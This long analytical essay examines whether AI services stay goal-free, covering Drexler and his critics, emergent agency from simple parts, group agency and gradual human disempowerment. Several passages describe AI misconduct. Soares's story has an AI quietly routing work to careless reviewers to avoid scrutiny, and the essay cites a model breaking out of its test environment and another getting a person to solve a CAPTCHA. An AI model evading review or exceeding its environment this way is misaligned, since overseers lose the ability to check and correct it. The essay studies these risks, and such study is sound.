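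Slate Star Codex reports a worry, which Drexler doesn't specifically discuss, that AI services will naturally be better at objective targets, such as clicks or profit, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's visitors something of real value. If so, companies will find it easiest to remove people from decisions with crude targets, where human judgement is most needed to correct the target.

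*Tools want to become agents* describes another route to agency, which its author considers a somewhat weaker argument. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, or can exclude such plans in the request. But someone who badly wants the result has a reason to agree, so the tool's recommendation would add to the commercial pressure.

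### Choosing what to learn

Branwen's claim about intelligence would matter even without time pressure. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If she tests parts at random temperatures, she will need about 2,000 tests to narrow the answer to one degree. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she will need ten, because halving 1,000 ten times gives slightly less than one. Branwen cites similar theoretical results, which show that on some simple problems, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

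He finds similar choices throughout modern AI. Some systems choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard case or which examples to train on next. Others design neural networks or carry out experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to attempt the movement it currently rates best, use the result to improve and repeat the process.

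Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough future for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof still allows the best tool to be as good as the best agent, and it doesn't establish whether an agent is safe or worth the resources it requires.

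The larger problem is that Branwen counts very different things as agency. The engineer following the halving rule chooses each test for the information it will provide, and a program could do the same without caring what happens to the parts. A translation program that spends longer on a difficult sentence is choosing among computations, and its choice need not depend on any effect outside the computer. The critic from the trading industry likewise said that a program that picks training examples is very far from full autonomy. Learning by experiment in the world is different. AlphaGo could practise on a simulated board, but a program that learns to run a business by running one has to try things on real customers.

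Language models seem to count against the claim that high ability requires learning by acting. Another of Branwen's critics argued that very large models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a fixed dataset, and that people can add agency afterwards where they want it. A partial answer in Branwen's essay is that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

The critic's point also becomes less reassuring as developers change their methods. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of making AI safe, treats training by prediction as safer than reinforcement learning, but says that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models apply less than they used to. Although language models show that a capable system doesn't have to learn everything by acting, developers who want abilities that existing text can't supply still have a reason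 to let their systems learn by acting.

### Dividing long work

Drexler's services model divides large projects among components with limited tasks. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share that understanding, or how one service would pass it on to another that wrote essays.

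A biography would raise the same difficulty if one service read the archive, another planned the chapters and a third wrote them. While drafting chapter nine, the writing service finds that two apparently friendly letters were sarcastic. Chapter two now needs a different account of the friendship, and letters that the archive service left out may have become important. The writing service can ask for them, but the archive service selected its material before there was any reason to consider tone. A single system that had read everything could reconsider all the letters at once.

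Ngo doubts that people can design the best modules for an AI, or even understand them, though he doesn't object to modular AI itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, had a similar doubt. In computer vision and language, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten systems whose stages people had designed, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single general system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

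Shared abilities give developers another reason to combine services. Ngo points out that people use mostly the same faculties for all their tasks. If services also need similar faculties, one system with all those faculties will be more efficient, especially if it can pick up new tasks without retraining. He also warns against defending the model by calling any useful computation a service. On that definition, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the lobes combined could be as dangerous as any other agent.

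General-purpose language models have largely confirmed this doubt about separate specialists, as Drexler's own concessions suggest. But a system can combine abilities without a lasting goal. One model could read the whole archive and write the whole biography, then stop when the publisher accepts the manuscript. Drexler's later designs allow a general model to fill each role, so they don't depend on specialists outperforming general models.

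Ngo's objection then applies mainly to whatever coordinates the roles. A coordinating service that could assemble other services for any new task would need to plan extremely well, understand much of the world and run long enough to carry out complex plans. If it had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. The argument then depends again on whether the divided version can compete with the undivided one.

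Limits on a planner also don't automatically limit its plans. In the discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, another participant in AI safety debates, asked about a bounded service asked to plan a cure for cancer. The service may have only ten minutes and one computer, but its plan can span fifty years and include killing everyone or deceiving those who might interfere. A person reading the plan could reject it, but Dai imagined someone in a hurry removing the part of the service that makes plans readable to people and sending the plans straight to other machines.

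Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan, not to the service that wrote it. He felt this made the problem easier to address, although he couldn't really explain why. One reason is that people can examine a written plan before anything happens, and a planner with no goals of its own won't try to protect the plan from changes. Both advantages disappear in Dai's case, because the machines start work before anybody examines the plan.

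Ngo expects companies to drop such checks to become more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another carries it out, the company no longer needs her. It may then combine its AI systems and give them an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The two disagree less about the danger than about how strongly competition encourages companies to do this. Shareholders decide whether to remove the executive, and a law could require a person to approve certain decisions, though this would slow the company down.

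Ngo accepted that a divided system could exist, but he expected more competitive unified agents to overtake it eventually. He thought services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before anyone built a unified superhuman system, and that services were significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. But he didn't want to rely on global coordination to stop people from building unified agents.

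### One part with the whole problem

Nate Soares turned this trade-off into a strict dilemma in his 2022 essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that if designers split AI into separate services, either the services lack the essential part of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. He was answering an imagined version of Drexler, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans he criticised.

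Soares counts an AI service as relevant only if it can help with an act large enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic system. A service that designed much better batteries would be valuable, but it wouldn't meet this standard. He expects unrestricted AI systems to improve rapidly and end the world before people using restricted services can save it. The claim that weak services are irrelevant therefore depends on a forecast about rival systems. Someone who expects slower progress, or governments that can restrain the rivals, has less reason to accept that claim. Soares thinks good enough global coordination would solve the problem, but he thinks the world is nowhere near achieving it.

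The other half of the dilemma assumes that a sufficiently intelligent component will have dangerous goals. On this point, Drexler relied on his case against collusion. A defender of a related open agency design suggested giving the most powerful component an engineering problem and a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the result must and must not do. A separate program would then check the design. If the component designed a bridge, the checker could try to prove that the bridge would carry the required load under the stated conditions.

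This would make the component's goals less important, because a bad design would fail the check whatever the reason for it. The hard part is writing the specification. A proof about a bridge doesn't cover side effects that the specification omits, and the defender admitted that people would struggle to formalise a good enough model of the world without help. Still, the proposal describes a possibility that the dilemma leaves out, a powerful component that works only through designs others can check. Soares needs a further argument to show that the component's intelligence would make this impossible.

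### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 Soares argued that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things. AI systems at the time did poorly at long projects and showed little sign of desire, and he thought these were more or less the same fact. He used "want" in a behavioural sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but it would make sense to say it had that goal if it threw out the oranges somebody had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

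Long tasks require something like a lasting goal because nobody can write the whole plan in advance. A research project with ten experiments, each with ten possible results, could unfold in ten billion ways. A successful researcher looks at each result and then decides what to do next. If every surprise changed the researcher's goal, the project would never finish.

Soares's critics mostly accepted that someone or something has to keep adjusting the plan, but they denied that the planner must therefore want the project to succeed. A system might answer "Which action would best achieve X?" very well, then answer the same question about Y equally well a minute later. The researcher could ask it about X again after each of the ten experiments. The project would stay on course because she kept asking about X, and she could abandon it by asking about something else.

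Arguments that AI is dangerous need a stronger kind of wanting, in which people can't change what the system pursues and the system undermines their attempts to test or stop it. A chess program has only the weaker kind. It can win however its opponent plays, so within the game it behaves as though it wants checkmate, but it does nothing if the opponent picks up the board and walks away. One critic objected that Soares's argument switches between the two meanings.

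Soares's defenders replied that this shows only that a system can plan for X without wanting X, and that the system may still want something else. A person can describe how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but she probably has some other goal in answering the question.

Soares also doesn't claim that an AI will want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. Contraception then let them satisfy many of these wants without leaving descendants. An AI might similarly learn to pursue a mixture of things that happened to accompany success in training. It would also have become very good at removing obstacles, and a person trying to switch it off would be one.

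Soares said that he gave even less argument for this part. The link between long tasks and behavioural wanting is close to a definition, and he called it almost tautological. A system that completes a difficult project despite surprises must keep working towards the project's target until the project is finished. It doesn't follow that the system will keep the target afterwards, substitute one of its own or resist a person who changes the target. The claim that long tasks require wanting holds only for the weak kind of wanting that the chess program has.

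Even if the critics are right about the model, the system around it could still be dangerous. A language model may answer each question without any goal beyond that answer, while its scaffold repeatedly prompts it for ways to advance the same project. The researcher in the earlier example could stop by asking about something else, but a scaffold sends whatever prompts its program specifies. Together, the model and scaffold would keep returning to the project after each setback, though someone who examined only the model would find little to worry about. One participant who defended goal-free models accepted that such a combination could want things in a worrying way.

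*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, applies the argument to newer systems. It claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both models found ways around obstacles, as we would expect from Soares's argument. But each was working on an assigned task, so neither case shows a goal that lasted beyond the task. The website also observes that companies are deliberately making AI more agentic because users want it, which would be a reason to expect agents even if Soares's theory of wanting were wrong.

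### Harmless steps that combine

Developers might try to keep a capable system safe by training it never to think about deceiving people. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) explains how this could fail even if the training seemed to work. Its example is an AI that designs experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. The AI has learned to stop any thought that might lead to deception, including thoughts about how people review its work.

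The AI is preparing an unusually long list of experiments. While looking for possible problems, it notices that longer lists have led to disproportionately longer delays. It infers that this list has a more than 1 per cent chance of blocking the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people read long lists before deciding whether to allow them. They reject many, but the developers kept the rejections out of the AI's memory so that it wouldn't learn to avoid interruptions. The AI therefore has no evidence that a rejection is harmless.

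The AI finds that the delays also depend on how unfamiliar the instructions are and on which people seem to be working that day. Whenever it gets close to the explanation, its training interrupts the thought. Another process in the AI detects that useful work keeps stopping and tries a method that has helped with other problems, which is to represent the situation as a network of points and weighted connections and search for a path to the goal. Some points represent the reviewers, and the weights represent how likely each one is to check the instructions carefully. The training against deception never covered networks like this, so nothing interrupts the search. The solution is to send about a dozen small requests first and the long list on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way to avoid careful review without having a thought that it recognised as deceptive.

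Each of these methods is useful for honest work. An AI that can't look for flaws, investigate delays or restate a problem in a simpler form will be bad at science, and the same kind of search helps AIs play strategy games and route data through computer networks. So developers can't simply train the methods away. They also can't test every combination, because with only twenty methods there are 1,860,480 ways to use five different ones in order.

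Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to think this way. He argues more generally that if deceiving people would help an AI achieve its objectives, improving its reasoning gives it more ways to discover and use that fact. The AI might even decide that another AI could do the job better and build one without copying its own restrictions. That step needn't involve any deceptive thought.

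Mark Xu of ARC, an alignment research group, read a draft and wondered why the AI would find such an elaborate solution before a more ordinary one. He also thought people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who seemed to think penalties might be enough. He expected shallow training in honest reporting to fail similarly, because an AI can understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

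Other critics blamed the AI's design. The AI applies all its intelligence to the experiments, while its honesty is only a set of forbidden thoughts. If it also wanted to be open with its supervisors, it would look for hidden deception in its plans as carefully as it looks for flaws in its experiments. Developers could also have it judge each finished plan by its effects, since the weekday schedule makes careful review less likely whether the AI found it by thinking about people or by searching a network.

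Checking a plan's effects is a better safeguard than checking individual thoughts, since new combinations of thoughts can lead to the same effect. But the AI still has to recognise that effect when the plan appears in an unfamiliar form. It is also difficult to train an AI to want to be open, because penalising deception can teach it to avoid getting caught. These replies show that the failure in Soares's story isn't inevitable, but they don't establish that current training methods would prevent it.

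Soares doesn't claim that deception is inevitable, and *Deep Deceptiveness* offers two ways to avoid it. Developers could understand the AI well enough to ensure that its methods never combine to exploit the advantages of deception. He considers this possible in principle, but thinks it would take far more mastery of the AI's workings than people expect. Alternatively, developers could make sure that deception wouldn't help the AI.

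The laboratory could do something like this for the delays. Suppose a careful reviewer takes five hours to read a list and a careless one takes one, so choosing the careless reviewer's day saves four hours. The laboratory could remove that saving by starting every approved list exactly six hours after it arrives. The AI might still prefer careless reviewers because they reject fewer lists, so the laboratory would also have to assign reviewers at random after each list arrives.

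The story also depends on memory and on an objective that lasts from one list to the next. A component that writes a single list and keeps no record of earlier delays couldn't work out when to send it. But two simple components could together produce the same schedule. Suppose one predicts how soon the laboratory will start work on a list, and the other schedules the lists to minimize total waiting time. The predictor learns that long lists start sooner on Thursdays, when the careless reviewer works, so the scheduler moves them to Thursday. A monitor looking for deceptive reasoning would find none in either program. Random assignment and the six-hour rule would still work, because they remove the advantage of Thursdays.

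## How a whole can pursue what no part wants

In the laboratory example, a predictor and a scheduler together send long lists to the careless reviewer, although neither program does anything wrong by itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a related problem in their 2011 book *Group Agency*: courts and committees can reach decisions that most of their members reject. A *group agent* is an organised collective, such as a company or a court, that forms and acts on its own beliefs and aims. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises the book's position that social scientists often need to attribute beliefs and aims to groups as well as to individuals, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. A company's aims depend on what its members think and do, but most members may not share them.

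### Three judges and one ruling

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer compensation. By law, she owes it if and only if her contract required her to repair the roof (p) and she failed to repair it (q).

| | p: the contract covered the roof | q: she failed to repair it | p and q: she owes compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
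| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority judgements contradict each other. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. List first presents it as a paradox about legal doctrine, then credits Pettit with arguing that any group can face it when forming joint judgements on connected questions.

If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the builder must pay, although two of the three judges think she owes nothing. If it votes only on the conclusion, she pays nothing. To stay consistent, the court must then deny either that the contract covered the roof or that she failed to repair it, although a majority accepts both premises. Either way, the court holds a view that most of its members reject.

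A different voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their proof from two years earlier that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions always produces consistent group judgements. The conditions are roughly that the procedure works for any consistent opinions the members bring, gives members equal weight, applies the same rule to every proposition and reaches a verdict on each.

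The three judges are enough to show the conflict. Two of them accept p, two accept q and two accept "not both p and q". A rule that counts votes and treats all propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because that means accepting "not p", "not q" and "both p and q". Real groups avoid this by giving up a condition, for instance by letting the votes on the premises settle the conclusion or by giving one member the final decision.

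Adding voters can make the contradiction more likely. If hundreds of AI models each accept p with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.6, all independently, about 60 per cent will accept each premise, but only about 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) will accept both. As the group grows, the probability that majorities accept each premise but reject the two together approaches 1.

The order of decisions also matters if the group treats earlier decisions as binding. If the court accepts p in March and q in June, it must hold the builder liable in September. If it votes on liability in June instead and rejects it, it must reject q in September, even though most of its judges accept q. A scaffold that stores its models' verdicts and returns them as settled facts would have the same problem.

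These votes can also decide what a system does. Say a retailer asks three planning models whether it should gain market share, whether price cuts are the only way to gain it, and whether to cut prices. The first model answers yes to all three questions. The second answers yes only to the first, because it recommends advertising instead. The third answers yes only to the second, because it recommends against gaining market share. If the software takes a majority vote on the first two questions and derives the answer to the third, it cuts prices even though two of the three models recommend against it. Someone who asked each model only whether to cut prices would expect the system not to cut them.

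One such vote doesn't make the software an agent. List and Pettit require a group agent to have beliefs about how things are and aims for how they should be, act on both, and keep them reasonably consistent over time. A crowd leaving a stadium isn't a group agent because it forms no joint view. A company can be one if it keeps records and its managers carry out the board's decisions. The dilemma explains how the company's aims can differ from its members', but not how large or harmful the difference will be. The retailer could end its price war by changing the voting procedure.

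List extended his work on group agency to AI in 2021. He worries about responsibility gaps, where a system causes harm and nobody can properly take responsibility for it. He argues that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his argument, summarises and disputes this proposal.

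The comment argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI's quality. It adds that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap only if they apply attributions of group responsibility that are independently justified. Group responsibility matters for systems built from components without goals, because the company that connected the components may be the only agent that can answer for the result.

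### Agency from simple parts

The members of List and Pettit's groups are already agents. Miehling and colleagues claim that a system can also have much more functional agency than its parts. The whole has to pursue an objective, model the effects of its actions and adapt, but no single part has to do all three.

The shop could meet them with three simple programs. One tries a new ordering rule on the first of each month, another adds up the month's profit, and the third brings back whichever rule has earned the most in the past year. None of them has information about customers. Suppose a unit costs £6 and sells for £10, unsold units go to waste, and demand is 100 a week. Ordering 80 earns £320 a week, ordering 100 earns £400 and ordering 130 earns £220, so the programs will eventually stop ordering 80, where the forecaster was stuck. If the wholesaler begins delivering only half of each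 order, they will eventually settle on ordering 200.

The three programs together pass the causal test for agency, although each follows a fixed rule. They may also learn to do something the owner would dislike. For example, if occasional empty shelves made customers hoard the product and pay more for it, the programs would settle on a rule that repeatedly left the shop out of stock.

Miehling and colleagues describe more elaborate ways for this to happen with language models. Models could learn from the results of their tools, and several models that share how confident they are could detect when the group should reconsider, although nobody designed any of them to do this. They base these mechanisms on research in psychology and neuroscience on how infants learn by handling objects and how brains correct their predictions. They acknowledge that designers have to supply the conditions for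 emergence. The analogies make composite agency plausible but don't show how common it is.

The paper's account of subgoals shows more directly how people could lose control of a system's aims. When one model divides a task and gives part of it to another, it chooses the other model's goal. The pair therefore chooses some of its own goals, even though each model chooses only how to reach the goal it receives. The longer the chain of subgoals, the less the person's instruction constrains the later ones. A request to reduce complaints about late parcels might become "shorten delivery times", then "find the addresses that cause delays", and then "stop delivering to those addresses".

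A monitoring model could look for bad subgoals, but someone would then have to monitor that model. Miehling and colleagues suggest borrowing residual control rights from the economics of contracts. These rights determine who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Machines could decide routine or urgent matters, and people could keep the strategic and irreversible ones. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that many small automated decisions could still add up to a large risk. In the parcel example, each dropped address would look routine, and a person would have to notice that the company had abandoned a whole district.

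### Is a market an agent?

Calling a market an agent may be just a convenient description. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, some people switch to tea and farmers elsewhere plant more coffee. The choices of buyers and sellers fully explain these changes, so saying that the market wanted to end the shortage adds nothing. Bennett's objection to the thermostat applies here too. A company is different because it has procedures for making plans and changing them when they fail.

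Some of this doubt extends to organised groups. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist. She contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account, which she describes as being about individuals who synchronise their intentions. Such an account could explain how people act together without treating the group as another agent.

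Even if the sceptic is right about markets, that should not reassure a regulator much. Suppose officials ban a cheap food additive that makes people overeat. Each manufacturer looks for a legal substitute because its competitors will, and within a year people are overeating again. The market didn't plan this, but the ban failed much as it would have against a determined opponent.

### Drift without an agent

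In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch called such patterns *robust agent-agnostic processes*. They lead to much the same outcome whichever agents take part and however those agents work internally. In a related idea, the "production web" that Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, automated companies trade with each other and grow beyond human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes this description to support its own argument.

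This might start with a freight company whose human dispatcher takes an hour to quote a price, while its competitors' programs take a second. Customers' purchasing programs accept the first reasonable offer, so the company loses orders to its competitors if its owner keeps the dispatcher. Replacing the owner with someone equally cautious would change nothing. No single company can stop this process by its own choices, but a rule that binds all of them could. For example, a law requiring every quote to wait an hour would remove the advantage of speed.

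The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described another kind of drift in the first part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, which widens the gap between those goals and what people want. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. For £1 million, the police could prevent 100 burglaries, reducing reports from 500 to 450. For £10,000, they could make the reporting form so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims complete it, reducing reports to 400. A program that looks for the cheapest way to lower reported crime will choose the tedious form, even if it has no desire to hide burglaries. Officials who rely on the same figures will think the town has become safer.

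Some critics doubt that either process could go far if every AI faithfully served its user. A resident could ask her assistant what was happening to the town, learn that the figures were misleading and ask how to organise a response. This would help if she wanted to know. But people's wishes conflict. She may want both a safe town and reassurance that it is already safe, and an assistant that reassures her still satisfies one of those wishes. Its developers could make it favour the wishes she would endorse on reflection, but they would then be deciding which of her wishes count.

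### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply this concern to society as a whole. They begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also serve people because they depend on human work and thought. A state needs citizens who can work, pay taxes and fight, and a culture that made its members unable to look after themselves would struggle to survive.

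AI could remove this dependence. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it nearly 6 per cent of its annual revenue and shuts down trains, hospitals and ministries. If wage taxes supply only 5 per cent of revenue and machines run the services, the same strike costs about 0.4 per cent and stops very little. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses much less by ignoring them or restricting their vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

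Individual employees also provide a check. A ministry that wants to falsify its statistics needs clerks to enter the false numbers, and a clerk can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. A component without goals of its own has no reason to do any of these. Drexler treats the absence of such goals as a safety advantage, and it does prevent the component from pursuing a plan against its users, but it also removes an obstacle for users with harmful plans. Developers could train the component to refuse unlawful instructions, but whoever controls its training could remove the refusals.

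Some incentives already harm people. A media company, for example, may profit from programmes that keep viewers awake at night, and AI could make it much better at producing them. The effects can also spread between institutions. Wealthy companies can lobby for weaker rules that let them automate more jobs, and use the media they own to persuade people that this is progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually and irreversibly lose their influence over all these institutions. They consider this an existential catastrophe even without a sudden takeover by machines.

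Solving a problem in one area can put a greater burden on another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living. They can no longer switch employers when they are treated badly, so they have to keep control of the government instead.

### Ownership, law and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a partly sympathetic critic, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some of them will still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running them because more AIs are easy to make, and governments can tax anything above that cost. People will also remain the customers for culture, even if AIs produce most of it.

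The critic finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AIs told them the truth, since they would know what was happening and have strong reasons to cooperate. The critic therefore thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely, and guesses that everyone losing power after the technical problem of alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument still identifies a real gap, because the loss of wages explains why most people would lose power but not why owners would.

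Supporters of the thesis replied that property depends on a state that enforces it. This is already true, as the critic pointed out, but losing property becomes more dangerous when people can't work to replace what they lost. A pensioner who loses her pension, for example, may starve. Supporters also denied that formal authority guarantees real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it.

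The example of the monarchy also supports the other side. It shows that an office can keep its title after losing its power, but much of that power changed hands through violence or the threat of it. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what could happen if they refused. One participant in the debate observed that this resembles a traditional AI takeover more than a gradual drift.

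Another disagreement is about whom a government's AIs would serve. If they serve the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions they don't really control. If they serve particular people, such as a president, those people gain the powers of a dictator. The critic asked why officials serving alongside the state's AIs wouldn't notice the problem and change the AIs' instructions. Perhaps they would, but whoever gained the power to change the instructions could then have a dictator's powers. A legislature could try to avoid both outcomes by dividing control of the instructions among several offices, as constitutions already divide control of armies and budgets.

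Competition could also stop leaders from acting on good advice. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over her domain afterwards. Rulers who refuse such bargains may fall behind and feel pressure to accept them too. The critic replies that a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Either outcome is possible, depending on how large the short-term advantage is and how quickly others can detect cheating.

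The critic also asked why the economy, culture and state wouldn't reinforce each other's good qualities, since they start in fairly good condition. Mutual reinforcement can work in either direction. Voters with money can support honest journalism, which helps them elect governments that protect their money. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on an outside push strong enough to reverse the cycle. They propose the replacement of human labour as that push, so their argument is weaker where people are still needed, or where a government distributes ownership widely before people stop being needed.

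*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how people could keep their votes and legal authority while real power gradually shifts to automated processes. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision.

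This is a conjecture about a future government, but officials could look for early signs of it. They could give reviewers cases with known errors and record how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers correct nine out of ten errors one year and only two out of ten a few years later, they still have the formal power to overrule the system, but it has become a much weaker safeguard.

### Changing what people want

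The claim that human customers will control culture assumes that their preferences come from outside it. Supporters of the disempowerment thesis replied that culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of it influences what people demand. The critic answered that people would own the AIs producing the culture, but those owners may simply want whatever earns the most money.

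Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI's influence on people's preferences is a problem even when the AI does what they intend. People's wishes depend partly on what the AI recommends, yet researchers often treat a person's intention as a fixed standard for judging the AI. A person's real choices may narrow even if each recommendation is acceptable and no AI seeks power.

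A simple recommender shows how. Suppose a listener has no preference between jazz and folk music, and her record contains one play of each. Every day the program suggests one of them with a probability equal to its share of past plays, and she listens to it. After the first day, one kind of music has two plays and the other has one, so the program has a two-thirds chance of suggesting the first kind again. In the long run, jazz's share of her listening is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. In one case out of five, one kind of music gets more than 90 per cent by chance, even though the program only follows her record.

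Mitelut and colleagues report related effects in simulations with truthful recommenders that don't coerce anyone. Small random biases grew through repeated interaction. When the AI could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others. The simulations show that this can happen in simple environments, but they don't measure how strongly real people resist repeated suggestions or how often they look for something new.

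The paper claims more broadly that AI systems will converge on reducing human agency, by design rather than by accident, because changing people's wishes is the simplest way to fulfil them. Whether they do depends on the training objective. If developers reward a system when the listener is satisfied at the end of the year, it may gain by making her easier to satisfy. It would gain nothing by changing her wishes if developers judged its choices by the wishes she stated in January. However, that standard would also count against a system that helped her discover music she came to love.

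Mitelut and colleagues think that people's intention to stay in control when they ask an AI for help is too weak a protection, because the AI may alter that intention. They want developers to make preserving human agency a separate goal and suggest hard-coded limits on an AI's influence over values. They concede that evaluating the effects on everyone's agency is computationally intractable. They also want AIs to make more of these evaluations, which would give machines considerable power over what counts as human control.

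### Resistance and reversal

People may also notice what is happening and fight it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that slows it. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to organised resistance. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters contested the use of AI through union bargaining and a strike in 2023. He also expects different paths in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and political systems differ.

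These examples are good evidence that societies don't remain passive, but weaker evidence that resistance would still work late in the process. Screenwriters could strike effectively because studios needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of dependence. Jedlička himself says the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. His argument is therefore strongest for the early stages, when workers can still stop production and voters can still change the law. Mobilisation could also speed up the process, because he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend AI's expansion because their jobs and income depend on it.

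People may also need to resist before it looks necessary. The critic of gradual disempowerment suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help them respond. This is a good reason to postpone detailed solutions, but not to give up the means of responding, such as experienced staff, independent courts and the right to strike, which people may be unable to rebuild quickly when they need them.

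*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A tax office that automates every assessment depends on its software. People can take the work back if the office still employs inspectors who can calculate a bill, holds records they can read and answers to a court that can order a refund. But nobody can check a bill once the inspectors have retired, only the software can read the records and the court relies on the same software, even though the right to appeal remains in the law.

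## Mathematical results on predictors without goals

A predictor that only outputs probabilities is simple enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about, but it can still affect the world. A prediction is *performative* if publishing or using it changes the chance that it comes true, as can happen when people read a forecast and act on it.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q, its estimate of the probability that a local bank will fail this year. If q is below one half, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If q is one half or more, so many depositors withdraw their savings that the bank fails with probability 0.98. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.98 would therefore both be exactly right.

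Forecasters often measure accuracy by *log loss*. For a forecast probability q, the loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. When a forecast can't affect the event, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, so the measure rewards honesty. For the bank, a forecast of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.10 × 2.303 + 0.90 × 0.105, or about 0.325. A forecast of 0.98 has an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.098, and no other forecast does better.

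The expected loss of a correct forecast is highest when the probability of the outcome is one half, and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. A forecast judged on its accuracy after publication therefore scores better if it makes the bank's outcome more predictable, which in this case means making failure more likely. If a run on the bank raised the probability of failure only to 0.60, the alarming forecast would have an expected loss of 0.673, and the calm one would score better.

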